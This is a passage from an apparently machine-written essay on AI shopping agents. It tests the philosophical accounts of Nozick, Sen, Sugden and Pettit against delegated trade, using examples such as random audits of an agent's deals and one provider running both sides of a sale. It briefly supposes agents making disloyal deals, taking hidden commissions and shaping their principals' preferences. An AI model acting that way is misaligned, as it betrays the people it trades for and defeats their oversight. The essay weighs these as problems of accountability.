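How much this harms her depends on whether providers compete. Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year through an agent and would pay 6% more to buy the same things itself. Doing without the agent would cost it $1,200 a year, and it would also have to spend time shopping. A provider with no rivals could take almost all of that $1,200, through fees or worse deals, before the household gave up on agents. If the household could switch to an equally good rival at the cost Leila faces, the provider could take only about $60 a year.

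*Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) argues that competition protects people from arbitrary power by letting them leave, and that republican theorists should therefore welcome competitive markets. This protection is weaker if competing AI agents run on the same model or take commissions from the same sellers, because switching agents then does little to free a customer from that power.

Sen and Sugden have further reasons to care about whether people can trade without an agent. A choice among five agents doesn't help someone who wants to make a decision herself. Governments faced a similar problem when shops began to refuse cash. New Jersey and New York City required most shops to keep accepting it, mainly to protect people without bank cards. The same reasoning would support a rule that shops must let people buy without an agent. It is harder to decide whether the rule should also limit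 how much more shops can charge those people. If shops couldn't charge them more at all, agent users would pay for part of a service they don't use. But without a limit, poorer households could be unable to afford to shop for themselves.

### Brokers, index funds and standing orders

Critics of delegated trade can argue that when an agent picks the seller, the price and the moment, money and goods still change hands, but nobody has really decided to trade with anybody. On this view, people would receive the benefits of trade but leave the decisions about their own lives to others.

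If exchange is free only when a person chooses each trade, then many arrangements people already accept are not free exchange. A standing order pays the rent every month without anyone thinking about it, but it is a tightly bounded mandate because the tenant chose the landlord, the amount and the date. An index fund buys shares in hundreds of companies that its investors couldn't name, but they have accepted a published rule, and anyone can check whether the fund followed it. Some brokers have an open mandate to buy and sell without asking their clients. American rules require written permission for this and forbid the broker to trade excessively in order to earn fees.

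Some people prefer not to know about their trades. A politician may put her investments in a blind trust so that she can't favour companies she owns. Looking at the trades would defeat the purpose, yet few people would say the trust has made her less free. Not seeing a deal therefore doesn't by itself make it unfree, so the general version of the hollowing-out objection fails.

A narrower objection to delegated trade still applies to AI agents, because they may lack features that existing arrangements have. A standing order needs no judgement, an index fund follows a rule that anyone can read, and a broker handles one part of a client's life under duties that a regulator enforces. An AI agent with an open mandate could have a broker's discretion over everything its principal buys and sells.

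Agents may make too many deals for people to approve each one. Krier's agents would settle small matters such as fumes, noise and parking all day long. If Leila's agent made 300 such deals a day and she spent ten seconds approving each, it would take her 50 minutes, which would be more trouble than putting up with most of the noise. A mandate that requires her approval for every deal does best on all four accounts, but it is unusable for the bargaining that proponents most want agents to do.

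She could check a random sample instead. Reading three deals a day would take half a minute, and if 2% of them were disloyal, she would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. This works only if she can recognize a disloyal deal. She would learn of the neighbour's offer only from the record of what the agent rejected and why.

Learning from behaviour creates a different problem, because an agent can help create the wants it then satisfies. If it always buys the same coffee, its principal may get used to that coffee, and the agent will record her contentment as a preference. She gets what she likes, but so does Pettit's prisoner who has learned to like prison, so this does not show that her preference is in control. Her preference is in control only if the agent would respond to a change in it. An agent that soon noticed she was leaving the coffee in the cupboard and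 asked about it would pass this test, but one that kept buying it would fail, even if she never complained.

A provider that serves everyone also has conflicts of interest that a single broker rarely has. Leila might have accepted as little as $500 for the piano, and the dealer might have paid as much as $1,200. If one company runs both agents and can see both figures, it can set the price anywhere between them. Both sides gain and consent whether the price is $550 or $1,150, but the company has decided which of them gets most of the surplus. Human agents usually need informed consent from both sides before representing them in the same deal, and some American states ban estate agents from doing so.

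Index funds show how harmless delegation can concentrate power that nobody meant to hand over. People buy them for the low fees, and the fund companies get to vote the shares. In 2017 the political scientist Jan Fichtner and colleagues found that the three largest index-fund companies together were the largest shareholder in 88% of the leading American companies that make up the S&P 500. The fund companies have since begun to let some investors choose a voting policy, which gives those investors part of the decision without making them pick stocks.

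Nozick anticipated something similar in his account of how a state could arise, in which people hire private agencies to protect their rights. An agency is more useful if it is stronger than the others, so customers move to the strongest until one dominates the area and resembles a minimal state. A trading agent's usefulness also depends partly on its relative strength, since some of what a strong agent wins comes from people with weaker ones. Nozick thinks a dominant agency can emerge without violating anyone's rights, so on his account an economy in which everybody ended up with the same provider could still be one of free exchange.

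### What each account would require

Nozick's account of free exchange is the least demanding. The principal must own what the agent trades, know how much authority she is giving it, and be safe from fraud, including fraud by the agent's provider. A hidden commission would probably breach the last condition, but a disclosed one wouldn't, even if the agent bought her a bad product.

On Sen's account, she should also keep the decisions she cares about. An effective veto lets her do this if she has time to use it and can see the main alternatives, so the agent should ask her before trading a house or an heirloom. For washing powder, it may be enough that she decided not to be asked. She also needs a workable way to trade without the agent, because deciding for herself is part of what matters on this account.

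A principal who satisfied Sugden's conditions might make fewer decisions, but she could always make others. She would need to be able to change her instructions quickly, cancel before delivery and buy things the agent has never suggested. His account favours short mandates over long ones, and mandates that permit over those that forbid. It requires the agent to explain itself only where the principal can't learn of an opportunity in any other way.

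Most of the conditions in Pettit's account apply to the provider. The account would require enforceable loyalty, reasons that the principal or an auditor can check, limits that the company can't change alone, and rivals she can easily switch to. She could be free even under an open mandate if all of these were in place, but might not be free even under an approval mandate without them.

The accounts also differ on how much better an agent is than a planner. A planner that takes people's goods without their consent fails Nozick's test, however well it treats them. It also does badly on Sugden's, since it offers people only the options it has thought of. For Sen, the loss of the power to decide would count against both an open mandate and a planner, although Leila can take that power back from an agent by giving it a new instruction.

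Pettit's account gives a weaker presumption in favor of trade. *Liberal Freedom* (2022) objects that republicans may use markets to limit the state's power but give no positive reason to value market freedom. Republicans also accept that a state can intervene in people's lives without dominating them, if citizens have effective control over what it does. A planner that people could question, appeal against and vote out might therefore leave them freer than an agent from a company without rivals. However, few planners have accepted that much control. Citizens must also wait for an election to remove one, while Leila can dismiss her agent in an afternoon if another is available.
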